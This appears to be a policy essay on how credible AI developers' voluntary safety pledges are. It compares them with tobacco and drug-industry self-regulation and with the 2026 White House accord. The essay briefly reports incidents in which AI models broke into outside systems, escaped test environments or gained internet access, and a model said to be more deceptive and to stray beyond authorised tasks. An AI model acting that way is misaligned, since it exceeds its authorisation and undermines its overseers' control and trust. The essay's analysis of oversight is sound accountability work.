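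Some of the new goals are easy to check, at least in part. In February, Anthropic set a goal of building, by 1 January 2027, an internal method of finding ways around its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. The method had to do at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find such weaknesses. The company completed the goal on 6 October, almost three months early, after comparing an automated system with the bounties it had run on its biological weapons safeguards (Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*). The goal specified a clear task and deadline, but Anthropic itself assessed whether the method was good enough.

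By 8 July Anthropic had issued four more versions of the policy. Anthropic (2026) posts marked-up copies on its policy page. These make revisions visible, and so perhaps more embarrassing, but they don't make the policy harder to revise.

In April 2025, OpenAI added an exception to its safety framework that allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such change publicly. Announcing an exception in advance is more honest than dropping a promise under pressure, but this exception also allows the least careful competitor to weaken everyone else's standards.

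Google's pledge on weapons had no such exception. Its 2018 AI Principles listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violates international norms. Google removed the list in February 2025. In a company blog post, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice president, cited global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead.

Google made the pledge in 2018, when it needed to calm employees revolting over a military contract, and withdrew it when it saw more reason to work on national security. An insincere firm would have done the same, as would a firm that meant the pledge and later changed its mind. Because Google was free to revise the pledge, outsiders could not tell from it which kind of firm Google was.

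Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows that a company can keep a limit it has pledged even when it loses government business as a result. But Anthropic also dropped its promise to pause, so it makes more sense to judge each pledge separately than to classify developers by whether they keep their word.

Sixteen companies made joint safety pledges at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. They included Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral AI from France, Samsung from South Korea and Zhipu from China. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to set thresholds above which it would consider a risk intolerable. The companies also committed not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

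Missed deadlines are easy to spot. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published only a draft in February 2025 and said a revised version would follow within three months, but it took about six. The promise not to develop dangerous models is much harder to check, because each company sets its own thresholds and nobody has the job of deciding whether a model has crossed them. Anthropic's decision to drop its pause seems hard to reconcile with the commitments it signed in Seoul, but those commitments provide no body to hear complaints. Their main achievement may be the frameworks, which lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union later used as a basis for legislation.

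### Costs that companies bore in 2026

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. From 20 September to 1 October it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, after a research model had gained limited access to the internet (OpenAI, 2026, *Managing frontier AI risk*). In late September it also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Reuters, the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

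These decisions delayed OpenAI's work in a very competitive market, so they are better evidence of caution than a statement of principles would be. It is less clear that a pledge caused them. OpenAI attributes the September pause to an earlier incident, and has since tightened its rules. That accident seems to have led to the new rules, but there is little sign that OpenAI paused because of an existing pledge.

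GPT-6.1 Astra is a better candidate for a case in which a standard changed a company's behaviour, since Jain gave the standard as the reason for holding the model back. But The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. OpenAI therefore also had a commercial reason to hold it back, because customers would not want such a model.

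OpenAI was also under pressure from the press and its investors. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, writes that The New York Times reported on 29 September that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models started breaking into other organisations' systems. Sam Altman said OpenAI would postpone its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". The company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time, which would make the postponement less of a sacrifice.

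On 30 November, nine months after dropping its promise to pause, Anthropic announced that it would delay the release of its next frontier model by six weeks to strengthen safeguards against unauthorised hacking. Amodei said he could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The pause applies to the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*), so it is narrower than the 2023 promise, which also covered training.

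A six-week delay presumably costs Anthropic some revenue, and Amodei writes that the company has given up revenue or part of its commercial lead many times for the sake of its mission. Yet *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares jumped on the news. If investors reward a delay, an insincere company can afford one too, so the delay is poor evidence of sincerity. A single day's trading is weak evidence, though, and investors may have liked the prospect of fewer hacking incidents. Nolan also notes that the announcement came while Anthropic faced growing criticism from AI safety advocates who had once been its closest allies, so the company needed to repair its reputation as well as secure the model.

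The delay shows that a developer can act cautiously without having promised to. But the developer has published no commitment that would entitle outsiders to expect another delay.

### The White House accord of 2026

On 29 September 2026, six companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's new term for AI. The signatories were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

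- Companies monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and make sure that the models do not hack into other systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the teams and auditors, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

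The accord followed a series of incidents in which models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had gained access to outside systems or gone beyond their test environments. It creates no legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. The text states that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense. Basu reports that Amodei described the accord to reporters as only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, credited the president with the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety.

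The accord had no deadlines at first. The administration's AI task force met the companies on 3 December and agreed dates for four main goals (Political Wire, 2026, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*). Each company must form its internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027 (The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). The companies have also set a date in January for board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

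The accord improves on the 2023 pledges because the companies have promised specific actions by set dates. In January, a journalist can ask each company to name its auditor. The accord also avoids some of the mismatches that Wang and colleagues criticised, because it applies only to companies that train or deploy frontier models or, in Nvidia's case, supply most of the chips for them.

Applying the four oversight questions to the auditors shows the accord's weaknesses. Reports of the accord do not specify which models, records or staff the auditors may examine. Each company hires its own auditor, and presumably pays it. The reports mention no right for auditors to publish their findings, or even to send them to the government. If an auditor objects, the board committee is supposed to see that the company fixes the problem, but the company does not have to delay a release in the meantime.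 Faisal notes that there is no penalty even for missing the accord's deadlines.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) applies a stricter test from political theory to AI governance. Accountability requires a competent body that can observe conduct, demand a justification for it and impose consequences. Under the accord, auditors can observe and directors can demand explanations, but any consequences depend on the company's own board. Rost compared six arrangements for governing AI and considered developers' voluntary commitments the weakest in design. This is one analyst's judgement and does not concern the accord specifically, but the accord also leaves enforcement to the companies.

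The companies must hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, so they may have to sign contracts before anyone has settled what the auditors should check. Each company can then write a demanding audit or an easy one into its contract, and unless it publishes the terms, outsiders will know only that it met the deadline.

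## The tobacco industry's pledges and sponsored science

American cigarette companies made public promises about health for half a century, and lawsuits later forced them to release millions of pages of internal documents. Historians and judges can now compare those promises with what executives wrote to each other at the time. Outsiders can rarely do this with AI developers, because their pledges are recent and their internal records are mostly private.

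### The "Frank Statement" of 1954

By 1953 the press was reporting research that linked smoking to lung cancer. The presidents of Philip Morris, R.J. Reynolds, Brown & Williamson, Lorillard and American Tobacco met that year to plan a joint response, and hired the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton. According to the D.C. Circuit's 2009 appeals ruling in *United States of America v. Philip Morris USA Inc*, they agreed that no company would seek an advantage by suggesting its cigarettes were less risky. A planning memo ruled out any claim that a filter or a special tobacco made a brand less likely to cause "you-know-what".

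*Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* recounts that the head of the firm, John Hill, convinced the executives that they would do better to support science than to shun it. On 4 January 1954 they published a full-page advertisement in more than 400 newspapers, with an estimated 43 million readers. The advertisement, the Tobacco Industry Research Committee's *A Frank Statement To Cigarette Smokers* (1954), said there was "no proof" that smoking was a cause of lung cancer. The companies wrote that they accepted an interest in people's health as a responsibility "paramount to every other consideration in our business". They promised to fund research into "all phases of tobacco use and health" through a new committee, with a reputable scientist in charge and an advisory board of scientists "disinterested in the cigarette industry".

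Readers could check some of this, such as whether the committee existed and who ran it. But the companies did not promise to publish what the research found, or say what they would do if it showed that smoking caused cancer. They could keep the checkable promises for decades without changing how they sold cigarettes.

Some executives may have believed what they signed. An industry lawyer later recalled that many officials in 1953 expected the claims about cancer to prove false. In *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc*, the trial judge, Kessler (2006), found that scientists had not reached a consensus before 1964. But in 1953 Claude Teague, a chemist at R.J. Reynolds, reviewed 78 scientific papers and concluded that the clinical data tended to confirm a link between heavy smoking and lung cancer. The Department of Justice's 2010 brief, *Philip Morris USA Inc. v. United States*, quotes Kessler's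 finding that the companies had already documented many known carcinogens in cigarette smoke. An executive could honestly have called the question open in 1954, but the advertisement left out evidence the companies already had.

### What the research committee funded

Hill & Knowlton ran the committee from one floor below its offices in the Empire State Building, according to Tobacco Tactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee*. In 1964 the committee became the Council for Tobacco Research. By 1986 its record included more than $130 million in research support and nearly 2,600 scientific papers.

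Much of this was good science, but little of it concerned smoking. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020), which compares the tobacco and technology industries, cites earlier research showing that most of the council's money went to work unrelated to the health effects of tobacco. The people who approved grants were usually lawyers, and they refused proposals acknowledging that smoking was dangerous or nicotine addictive. In a 1989 survey, only one in six of the council's scientists said their research had anything to do with smoking and health.

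The unrelated research still helped the companies by associating them with universities and well-known scientists, without anyone having to distort a result. At a product liability trial in Mississippi in 1990, jurors saw a list of all the universities and medical schools that had received council grants. Science's *Tobacco Money Lights Up a Debate* reported that Philip Morris later funded work even further from tobacco, giving a new institute for basic biology $15 million a year for 15 years. The institute's leader was Sydney Brenner, one of the best-known molecular biologists in the world.

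The council also paid for "special projects" meant to produce favourable findings, and for witnesses who could testify for the industry in court. Some of the research the industry sought out explored whether keeping pet birds, rather than smoking, caused lung disease. The companies then cited scientists they had paid as if the scientists were disinterested. According to the Department of Justice, the companies set up a separate body for research on second-hand smoke in a way designed to "hide" their involvement.

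A public relations specialist at the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying arm, called this a "holding strategy" in a 1972 memo, which Kessler's opinion quotes and SourceWatch reproduces. The strategy consisted of "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it", defending people's right to smoke, and encouraging scientific research. *Inventing conflicts of interest* (Brandt, 2012) argues that it depended on giving academics a conflict of interest. The industry needed scientists because a cigarette company's press release would have persuaded few people that scientists disagreed.

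The council would have done fairly well on one of the four oversight questions, since its grantees published thousands of papers. But the companies chose the advisory board, paid for everything and did not have to respond to any finding. A right to publish is worth much less when the company under scrutiny also decides which research gets funded.

### The advertising code and the law of 1965

In July 1963 the public relations director of Brown & Williamson wrote that, by general agreement, the industry was in a "grave crisis". Six months later the US Surgeon General reported that smoking caused lung cancer in men. Officials at every level of government began to consider restrictions on cigarette marketing.

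In 1964 the manufacturers answered with an advertising code that banned advertisements aimed at people under 21 and restricted health claims. They hired Robert Meyner, a former governor of New Jersey, to administer it. Meyner could fine a company up to $100,000, whereas the 2026 White House accord on AI has no penalties. But the code bound only companies that chose to remain in it, and Kessler later found that the industry had marketed cigarettes to young people while denying it.

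The Federal Cigarette Labeling and Advertising Act of 1965 required a warning on each packet that smoking "may be hazardous to your health", which was milder than what the Surgeon General had concluded. *Compromise or Capitulation?* (Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks, 2009) explains that, in return, the act barred states and cities from controlling cigarette advertising. It also stopped the Federal Trade Commission, for several years, from requiring warnings in advertisements. The act's preemption of state and local rules is a precedent for current proposals that federal law should override state laws on AI.

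The pledge, the research and the statute each made the others more useful to the industry. The Frank Statement told smokers that it was still an open question whether smoking was harmful, and that the companies were looking into it. The council's grants made that claim believable because serious scientists were visibly doing the research. Once the Surgeon General had concluded that smoking was harmful, the companies could no longer hope to avoid all regulation, but they could accept a weak rule that blocked stronger ones. The warning also let them argue, when sick smokers sued, that the smokers had known the risk, even though the Tobacco Institute was still telling the public that the risk was unproven.

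It is harder to say how much of the delay in regulation the pledge caused. Tobacco was a major crop with defenders in Congress, who would probably have resisted strict laws even without a research council. Congress still banned smoking on short domestic flights in 1988 and extended the ban in 1989 and 2000, despite vehement opposition from the companies. Glantz and colleagues call this public health advocates' one unequivocal success against tobacco in Congress. They contrast it with a 1970 compromise that took cigarette advertisements off television and radio but also ended broadcasters' obligation to carry free anti-smoking messages, which had been affecting viewers more than the advertisements did.

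### What the courts found

The US government sued the tobacco companies in 1999 under a law against racketeering. Judge Kessler heard nine months of evidence, including 84 live witnesses and almost 14,000 exhibits. In August 2006 she ruled that the companies had defrauded smokers by falsely denying, among other things, that smoking caused disease, that nicotine was addictive and that they marketed to the young. The appeals court largely upheld the ruling in 2009, writing that the companies' statements were not "accidental falsehoods, or sincere attempts to persuade".

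Kessler did not accept all of the government's allegations. She found no proof, for example, that the companies had deliberately avoided selling a less hazardous cigarette. She also issued no orders against one manufacturer, Liggett, because she concluded that it was unlikely to break the law again. Liggett had admitted that smoking was addictive and caused cancer, voluntarily restricted its advertising, and helped state and federal lawyers with their claims against its competitors. Its admission was credible because a company that still intended to deceive smokers would be unlikely to give evidence to the people suing the industry. But Liggett sold mainly discount cigarettes and did little advertising, so it may have had less to lose than Philip Morris.

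Kessler ordered the other manufacturers to publish corrections. According to the American Lung Association's *The Gavel that Unraveled the Tobacco Industry*, appeals and delays held them up until 2017 and 2018, more than 60 years after the Frank Statement.

### Campaigns against youth smoking

From the 1980s, the industry also promised to help keep children from smoking. *Harmful Marketing* describes a campaign that supposedly taught parents how to do this. The companies introduced it in states that were considering restrictions on marketing to young people, and obtained endorsements from doctors and legislators. They intended the campaign to reassure politicians that regulation was unnecessary, and never meant it to reach parents. A doctor who endorsed it may have sincerely wanted fewer children to smoke, which would have made the endorsement more useful to the companies.

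Philip Morris reached teenagers with its "Think. Don't Smoke" advertisements. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Big Surprise* cites a 2009 study in which young people who remembered the advertisements thought better of cigarette companies and were less likely to say that they would not smoke in the next year. The study gives no sign that the campaign discouraged smoking, but it does not prove that the campaign encouraged it, because people who already liked the companies may have remembered the advertisements better.

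Documents from Britain are more explicit about motive. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* concludes from a 1989 strategy paper, written for a major UK-based tobacco company, that the companies knew their voluntary agreements on labels and marketing did not work. They promoted the agreements anyway, to prevent mandatory rules and to improve their access to governments.

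### Philip Morris asks for regulation

By the late 1990s, denial had become expensive. In 1998 the four largest companies agreed to pay 46 states $206 billion over 25 years to settle lawsuits. Philip Morris's new chief executive, Michael Szymanczyk, thought the company was "out of alignment with society's expectations".

In 2000 he backed a corporate responsibility task force of 23 senior employees and consultants. *The Big Why* (McDaniel and Malone, 2012) reconstructs its work from 150 internal documents. The task force's members spent nine months asking what the company contributed to society, and several times wrote down the question "Why do we exist?" They considered an apology for the past and large changes to marketing. In an early draft of their principles, in April 2001, they wrote that a responsible corporation must create "social value as well as economic value". The version employees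 received in October mentioned neither kind of value and included a promise of returns to the parent company.

These discussions seem sincere, since nobody expected the public to see them. But the task force could only make recommendations, a company lawyer reviewed all its documents, and senior managers made the decisions. Its members' doubts about the business didn't affect whether the company sold cigarettes.

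Philip Morris also began to support regulation by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and in 2004 it backed the same bills as major health groups, according to Givel (2005). It had several reasons. Its market research found that 63% of the public thought FDA regulation would lead people to believe that cigarettes can be safe (UCSF's *Study shows Philip Morris pursued tobacco regulation to enhance its image* (2005)). A 1998 company paper proposed that the government take on informing consumers about the risks, which might have shifted some legal liability away from manufacturers. Philip Morris was also the market leader, and rules that make it hard to introduce new products tend to protect the leader.

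A law can be good even if it serves a company's interests. The act Congress passed in June 2009 let the FDA set standards for tobacco products and restrict their marketing. It banned many flavours, required large picture warnings, and repealed the 1965 rule that had kept states from regulating cigarette advertising. It also forbade manufacturers to suggest to consumers that the FDA endorsed their cigarettes, which guarded against the danger shown in Philip Morris's market research.

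Glantz and colleagues thought the health groups had still conceded too much. The act stopped states from setting their own product standards, exempted menthol from the ban on flavours and barred the FDA from removing all nicotine. It put three non-voting industry representatives on the committee that advises the agency on science. It also required regulators to consider whether a rule was technically achievable and whether it might create a black market, which gave companies grounds to sue. Eubanks had directed the government's legal team in the racketeering case, so she knew the industry's record well but was not a neutral observer.

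They wrote within weeks of the act's passage, so they could only predict its effects. One prediction looked sound by 2012, when a federal appeals court struck down the FDA's first set of picture warnings after other tobacco companies sued. Still, the act ended a 44-year ban on state advertising rules and gave a public agency powers that no industry code had offered.

### The comparison with technology companies

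Abdalla and Abdalla looked for the same pattern in how 14 technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, supported universities. They looked for parallels to four purposes of academic funding described in research on tobacco: to make a company look responsible, influence universities, shape scientists' questions and find sympathetic academics.

To measure how common these financial ties were, they collected the published CVs of computer science research faculty at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. They recorded who had received a grant or award from one of the companies, and who had any financial tie, including student funding or an internship. They counted faculty as AI ethics researchers if they had published at least one paper on the subject between January 2015 and April 2020. The percentages leave out people whose CVs gave too little information.

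| Faculty group | Number of people | Direct company funding | Any financial tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 267 | 77 of 149 (52%) | 125 of 148 (84%) |
| AI | 135 | 48 of 83 (58%) | 75 of 85 (88%) |
| AI ethics | 49 | 19 of 33 (58%) | 32 of 33 (97%) |

The paper states that 58% of AI ethics faculty are looking to these companies for money. But funding was unknown for 16 of the 49 faculty, so the true share could be from 39% to 71%. The 58% also includes people who received a single award years earlier. AI researchers in general, whether or not they studied ethics, received direct funding at the same rate. The figures therefore show that company money is common in the field, but not that companies single out their potential critics.

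Abdalla and Abdalla also found that ten of 17 position papers on AI and society in *Nature* and *Science* had an author with a past or present financial link to one of the companies, and that the main academic conference on fairness in AI had accepted company sponsorship every year. They cite leaked documents in which Google told its scientists to "strike a positive tone".

None of these figures is evidence that the money changed anyone's conclusions. Studies of tobacco research compared industry-sponsored symposia with others and found that the sponsored ones were more skewed and of poorer quality. A similar test in AI would compare funded and unfunded researchers' findings on the same question. Mohamed Abdalla disclosed a past internship at Google, which would count as a financial tie under the paper's own definition, yet he co-wrote a severe criticism of the industry.

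Some academics who read early drafts objected that peer review would catch biased work. Abdalla and Abdalla reply that medical journals also had peer review, and it did not solve the problem of tobacco money. The reply is a good one, because reviewers can find errors in a paper but cannot review studies that nobody funded. Abdalla and Abdalla also acknowledge that they chose tobacco partly to provoke a "negative gut reaction" in readers who saw no conflict of interest. The comparison may get readers' attention, but it also invites them to assume a level of deceit that the paper does not claim to prove. The paper does not claim that technology companies intend to influence academia, because it has no internal documents like those from the tobacco lawsuits.

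The data also predate the current industry. Anthropic did not exist when data collection ended in 2020, and AI safety research has since grown much larger. Abdalla and Abdalla recommend that all researchers publish their complete funding history, which would make the count far easier to repeat.

### Where the analogy fails

Tobacco companies denied a harm they knew about, whereas AI developers often publicise the dangers of their products. Olah told a Vatican audience about the pressures that could lead Anthropic astray, and several developers have disclosed that their models broke into other organisations' systems. AI companies also compete on safety, which cigarette makers agreed in 1953 not to do.

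Philip Morris's later history makes that contrast less reassuring, because a company can admit a danger and still try to control how others respond to it. In 1997 Philip Morris conceded that smoking was addictive "under some definitions", and *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction* reports that its leaders came to see advantages in the admission.

The science is also less settled for AI than it was for smoking by 1964. After that year, calls for more research on whether smoking caused cancer were mostly a way to postpone action. AI researchers disagree about how likely the worst outcomes are, and many of their questions are still open. To tell useful research from research meant to delay action, outsiders would need to know whether a project could produce an answer that the funder dislikes, and whether the researchers could publish it.

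In one respect, AI developers have more control over the evidence than the cigarette makers did. Two surgeons published a paper linking smoking to lung cancer in 1939, and others confirmed the link in 1950. These researchers worked from patients and medical records and did not need the companies' permission, so the industry could attack their studies but not stop them. Much of the evidence about an AI model comes from its training data, internal tests and usage logs, which the developer owns. Independent researchers can test a released model, but they usually cannot see what its developer learned before the release. A developer can therefore keep a question open by declining to share its data, without funding rival studies. Abdalla and Abdalla suggest a law requiring companies to let unaffiliated academics examine their systems.

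## The pharmaceutical industry: self-regulation under a state regulator

Drug companies write codes of conduct and pay for outside advice, but unlike American cigarette makers for most of the twentieth century, they also need a regulator's permission to sell their products. In the United States, the FDA must accept a company's evidence that a new drug is safe and effective before anyone can sell it. The industry's codes deal mainly with conduct after approval, such as how companies advertise a drug and what hospitality they offer to doctors.

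### How the regulator got its power

In 1937 a Tennessee company sold an antibacterial medicine, Elixir Sulfanilamide, in a poisonous solvent whose safety it had not tested. The medicine killed more than 100 people, many of them children. The next year Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. But companies could start selling the drug if the FDA did not object within a set time.

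Thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies around 1960, mostly outside the United States. An FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, had kept it off the American market by repeatedly asking for more evidence. In 1962 Congress required companies to prove that a drug is effective as well as safe, and to wait for the FDA's approval before selling it. Since then, a drug has stayed off the market while the reviewers are unsure. OpenAI, by contrast, releases a model unless its safety committee steps in.

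In both cases reformers already had a bill before Congress, and it got enough votes to pass because of a disaster. Industry pledges could not replace legislation. British drug companies adopted a code on promotion in 1958, the year thalidomide went on sale in Britain, but rules on advertising could not stop pharmacies from selling a dangerous drug.

### The record of the British and Swedish codes

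British and Swedish regulators have delegated much of the policing of drug advertising to the industry's trade associations. Each association appoints a body that rules on complaints, publishes its decisions and collects charges from companies that break the association's code. *Complaints, Complainants, and Rulings Regarding Drug Promotion in the United Kingdom and Sweden* (Zetterqvist, Merlo and Mulinari, 2015) examines the rulings from 2004 to 2012.

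| | United Kingdom | Sweden |
|---|---|---|
| Cases in breach of the code | 597 | 536 |
| Cases the body treated as serious | 100 | 101 |
| Complaints from other drug companies | 26% | 28% |
| Complaints from the body's own monitoring | 0.2% | 47% |
| Average yearly charges, 2009–2012 | €765,000 | €447,000 |
| Charges as a share of drug sales, 2009–2012 | 0.0051% | 0.014% |

Britain and Sweden each averaged more than one breach a week, most often a misleading claim about a drug. For every €1 million of sales, companies paid about €51 in charges in Britain and €140 in Sweden. The charges are meant to help pay for the system, not to punish companies. In the United States, the Department of Justice recovered nearly $10.5 billion from the industry through whistleblower lawsuits between January 2009 and September 2012, or about 0.8% of prescription drug sales.

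Zetterqvist and colleagues conclude that the codes failed to deter misconduct. Their best evidence is that companies reoffended. Seven companies committed more than ten serious breaches each, and after three successive rulings against it, Bayer kept claiming that its impotence drug Levitra worked rapidly. The total number of breaches is harder to interpret, since a code that nobody enforced would have no recorded breaches. The White House AI commitments of 2023, for example, produced no rulings because nobody was responsible for making them. The study also has no comparison with similar countries that lacked a code, so it cannot show how much worse the advertising would have been without one.

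### Why rivals make good complainants

A company that sells a diabetes drug loses sales if a competitor hides a side effect of a rival drug. Its scientists know the research well enough to spot a misleading claim, and its sales staff hear from doctors what the competitor has been telling them. The company therefore has the motive and the knowledge to complain, whereas a patient usually has neither. In both countries, a company whose complaint fails has to pay the charge, which discourages frivolous accusations.

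Rivals don't reliably expose each other's breaches, though. The codes require them to try to settle a dispute privately first, so the public may never learn of a breach they resolve between themselves. They also have little reason to complain about a practice they all share. When the cigarette makers agreed in 1953 not to compete on safety, they removed the motive to complain about each other, which such a system depends on.

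Employees can fill part of this gap. The British body normally keeps the names of individual complainants confidential, and it received 45 complaints from current or former industry employees. The Swedish body received no complaints from employees, and it does not normally keep complainants' names confidential.

If nobody complains, a self-regulatory body has to look for breaches itself. Swedish drug companies must send theirs copies of their printed and online advertisements, and its checks led to 430 cases. The British body also had a duty to monitor advertising, but its monitoring led to only two cases in nine years. A code for AI developers could likewise rely on rivals to report breaches, because developers have the skills to test one another's released models. They could not see one another's internal tests, so reports from employees would matter more.

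An industry code can also weaken the state regulator. The Swedish regulator takes its own complaints to the industry's body and usually accepts the rulings even when it disagrees. *Misleading Advertising for Antidepressants in Sweden* (Zetterqvist and Mulinari, 2013) reports that opponents of more government oversight of drug promotion cited the supposed success of self-regulation.

### Trial registration: from a promise to a duty

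A company that runs ten trials of a drug and publishes only the three that went well can mislead doctors even if everything it publishes is true. If it has to list every trial publicly at the start, outsiders can see which results are missing.

The US registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000, and registration was voluntary for many trials. Leading medical journals then announced that from 2005 they would refuse to publish trials that had not been registered in advance. A 2007 law required the sponsors of many trials of drugs and medical devices to register them and to post the results within a year of collecting the last data on the main outcome. A rule clarifying which trials the law covered did not take effect until 2017. A sponsor that fails to report can be fined up to $14,724 a day for each trial, according to *Evaluating the current landscape of clinical trials registration and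 results reporting policies*.

In *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre checked every trial they could identify as due to report results under the new rule by September 2019. Of 4,209 trials, 41% had reported on time and 64% had reported at all. After adjusting for other differences, they found that companies' odds of reporting on time were about three times those of universities and other non-industry sponsors. Trials sponsored by the US government had the lowest on-time rate, at 31%. DeVito and colleagues estimated that the FDA could have collected more than $4 billion in fines but found no sign that it had imposed any. The agency told them it aimed for "voluntary compliance with the law".

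The FDA has mostly kept to that aim. In response to a petition, it agreed to publish its preliminary warnings but declined to impose fines, citing its discretion (Citeline, *Clinical Trial Reporting*). By April 2026, it had sent 232 preliminary warnings since 2013 and eight formal notices since 2021 (FDA Law Blog, *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t*). The penalties column is empty in the FDA's list of those notices (*ClinicalTrials.gov*). Two more companies received noncompliance letters in October (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*).

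On 30 March 2026 the FDA also sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers. Marty Makary, then its commissioner, accused companies of suppressing unfavourable results "far too often". Christopher Morten, a law professor who led the petition, worried that the reminders would be "more symbolic than substantive". Till Bruckner, who founded the campaign group TranspariMED, expected them to get hundreds of missing results disclosed, because similar reminders had worked in Europe.

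Reporting has improved even without fines. In September 2019, 36% of trials due to report results had not done so. In 2026, an independent tracker put the figure at 21.5%, and the FDA's analysis put it at 29.6%. TranspariMED's *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities* attributes much of the enforcement problem to a badly written law, which requires officials to search each trial's files to find out whether the law covers it.

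A legal duty may also influence sponsors who have little fear of a fine. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* (Malički, Nachev et al., 2025) examined 1,091 trials that finished collecting their main data between 2014 and 2017. Only 46% had posted summary results in the registry. The law required results from 92 of the trials, and only two of those were both overdue and the responsibility of a California university. The comparison is rough because trials covered by the law may differ in other ways. Many universities also monitor these trials more closely, but that monitoring is probably itself an effect of the law.

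### Patient groups and paid bioethicists

Drug companies also seek support from people the public trusts more than it trusts them. Suppose a charity for people with a rare disease gets a third of its budget from the maker of a new treatment. When its members ask the FDA to approve the drug, they may be sincere, and they know more than any official about living with the disease. But if the charity came to doubt the drug, saying so would put that funding at risk. Disclosing the payment lets officials take this into account, but the charity still depends on the money.

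Payments to charities can also increase sales directly. Law360's *Dompé To Pay $32M Over Foundation Co-Pay Kickback Claims* reports that the US arm of the Italian company Dompé agreed in September 2026 to pay $32 million to resolve government allegations about its donations to patient assistance foundations, which help people pay for medicines. The donations were allegedly meant to induce purchases of the company's eye drops. These foundations are different from groups that campaign for patients, but donations to them can also make commercial spending look like charity.

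Carl Elliott, a bioethicist at the University of Minnesota, has criticised the industry's payments to his own profession since *Pharma Buys a Conscience* (2001). *Should Journals Publish Industry-Funded Bioethics Articles?* (Elliott, 2005) lists bioethics centres, lectureships, advisory panels and conferences that drug and biotechnology companies had begun to fund. Eli Lilly, for example, had funded work on the ethics of recruiting homeless people for research, a question in which it had an interest because it runs trials.

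A task force set up by two American bioethics societies found paid consulting acceptable. Its members reasoned that bioethicists can influence companies only if they take part in the discussion. Eight of the ten members had done such consulting themselves, according to *Conflicted Bioethicists* (2005), a summary of another article by Elliott. That makes their approval much less reassuring to outsiders, though it doesn't refute their argument, since people who have advised companies are well placed to know whether companies listen.

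In *On Pharma-Funded Ethicists*, Elliott (2013) told another critic, Rob MacDougall, that perfect impartiality was not the goal. That seems right, because we forbid judges to take money from one side even though they have opinions too. Ethicists also have practical reasons to accept industry money. Scientific American noted, in a discussion of Elliott's work, that universities with shrinking budgets encourage staff to raise funds from companies.

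The harm Elliott describes is mostly that bioethicists stay silent. He wrote in the London Review of Books that prominent doctors had sharply criticised the industry's influence, while the response from bioethicists was "surprisingly subdued". This is only his impression, and bioethicists may have been quiet for other reasons. But if industry money does keep them quiet, peer review would not reveal it, just as it did not reveal the effect of tobacco money.

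### Does the industry capture its regulator?

Drug companies also fund a large share of the FDA's drug reviews, through fees that US law has required since 1992. In return, the FDA commits to deadlines that it negotiates with the industry every five years. This arrangement might lead the agency to treat the companies as customers.

Some of its conduct fits that suspicion. The FDA lets companies finish some studies after approval so that products reach patients sooner. *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years* (Hilzenrath, 2026) found that many of these studies were behind schedule or overdue. However, RAPS's *Study: Most sponsors complete postmarketing trials* describes research in which companies had completed the studies for nearly nine in ten of the drugs that had such obligations at approval. Both findings can be true, because a company can finish a study years late. In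 the meantime, patients would be taking a drug without the evidence the FDA had asked for.

A shortage of staff and an unclear law explain the missing fines for unreported trials better than capture does. The FDA has been just as lenient with universities and government agencies, which report less reliably than companies and contribute little in fees. Sometimes the leniency comes from Congress. The law requires companies to test some drugs in children but forbids the FDA to fine them when the studies are late, as nearly half of those examined in *Delays in Pediatric Studies Required Under the US Pediatric Research Equity Act* were.

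The fees also differ from an ordinary client's payments because the law obliges a company to pay whether or not the FDA approves its drug, and a company that dislikes the decision cannot choose another reviewer. An AI developer that chooses its own auditor under the White House accord of 2026 can look for a more agreeable one next time.

### What carries over to AI

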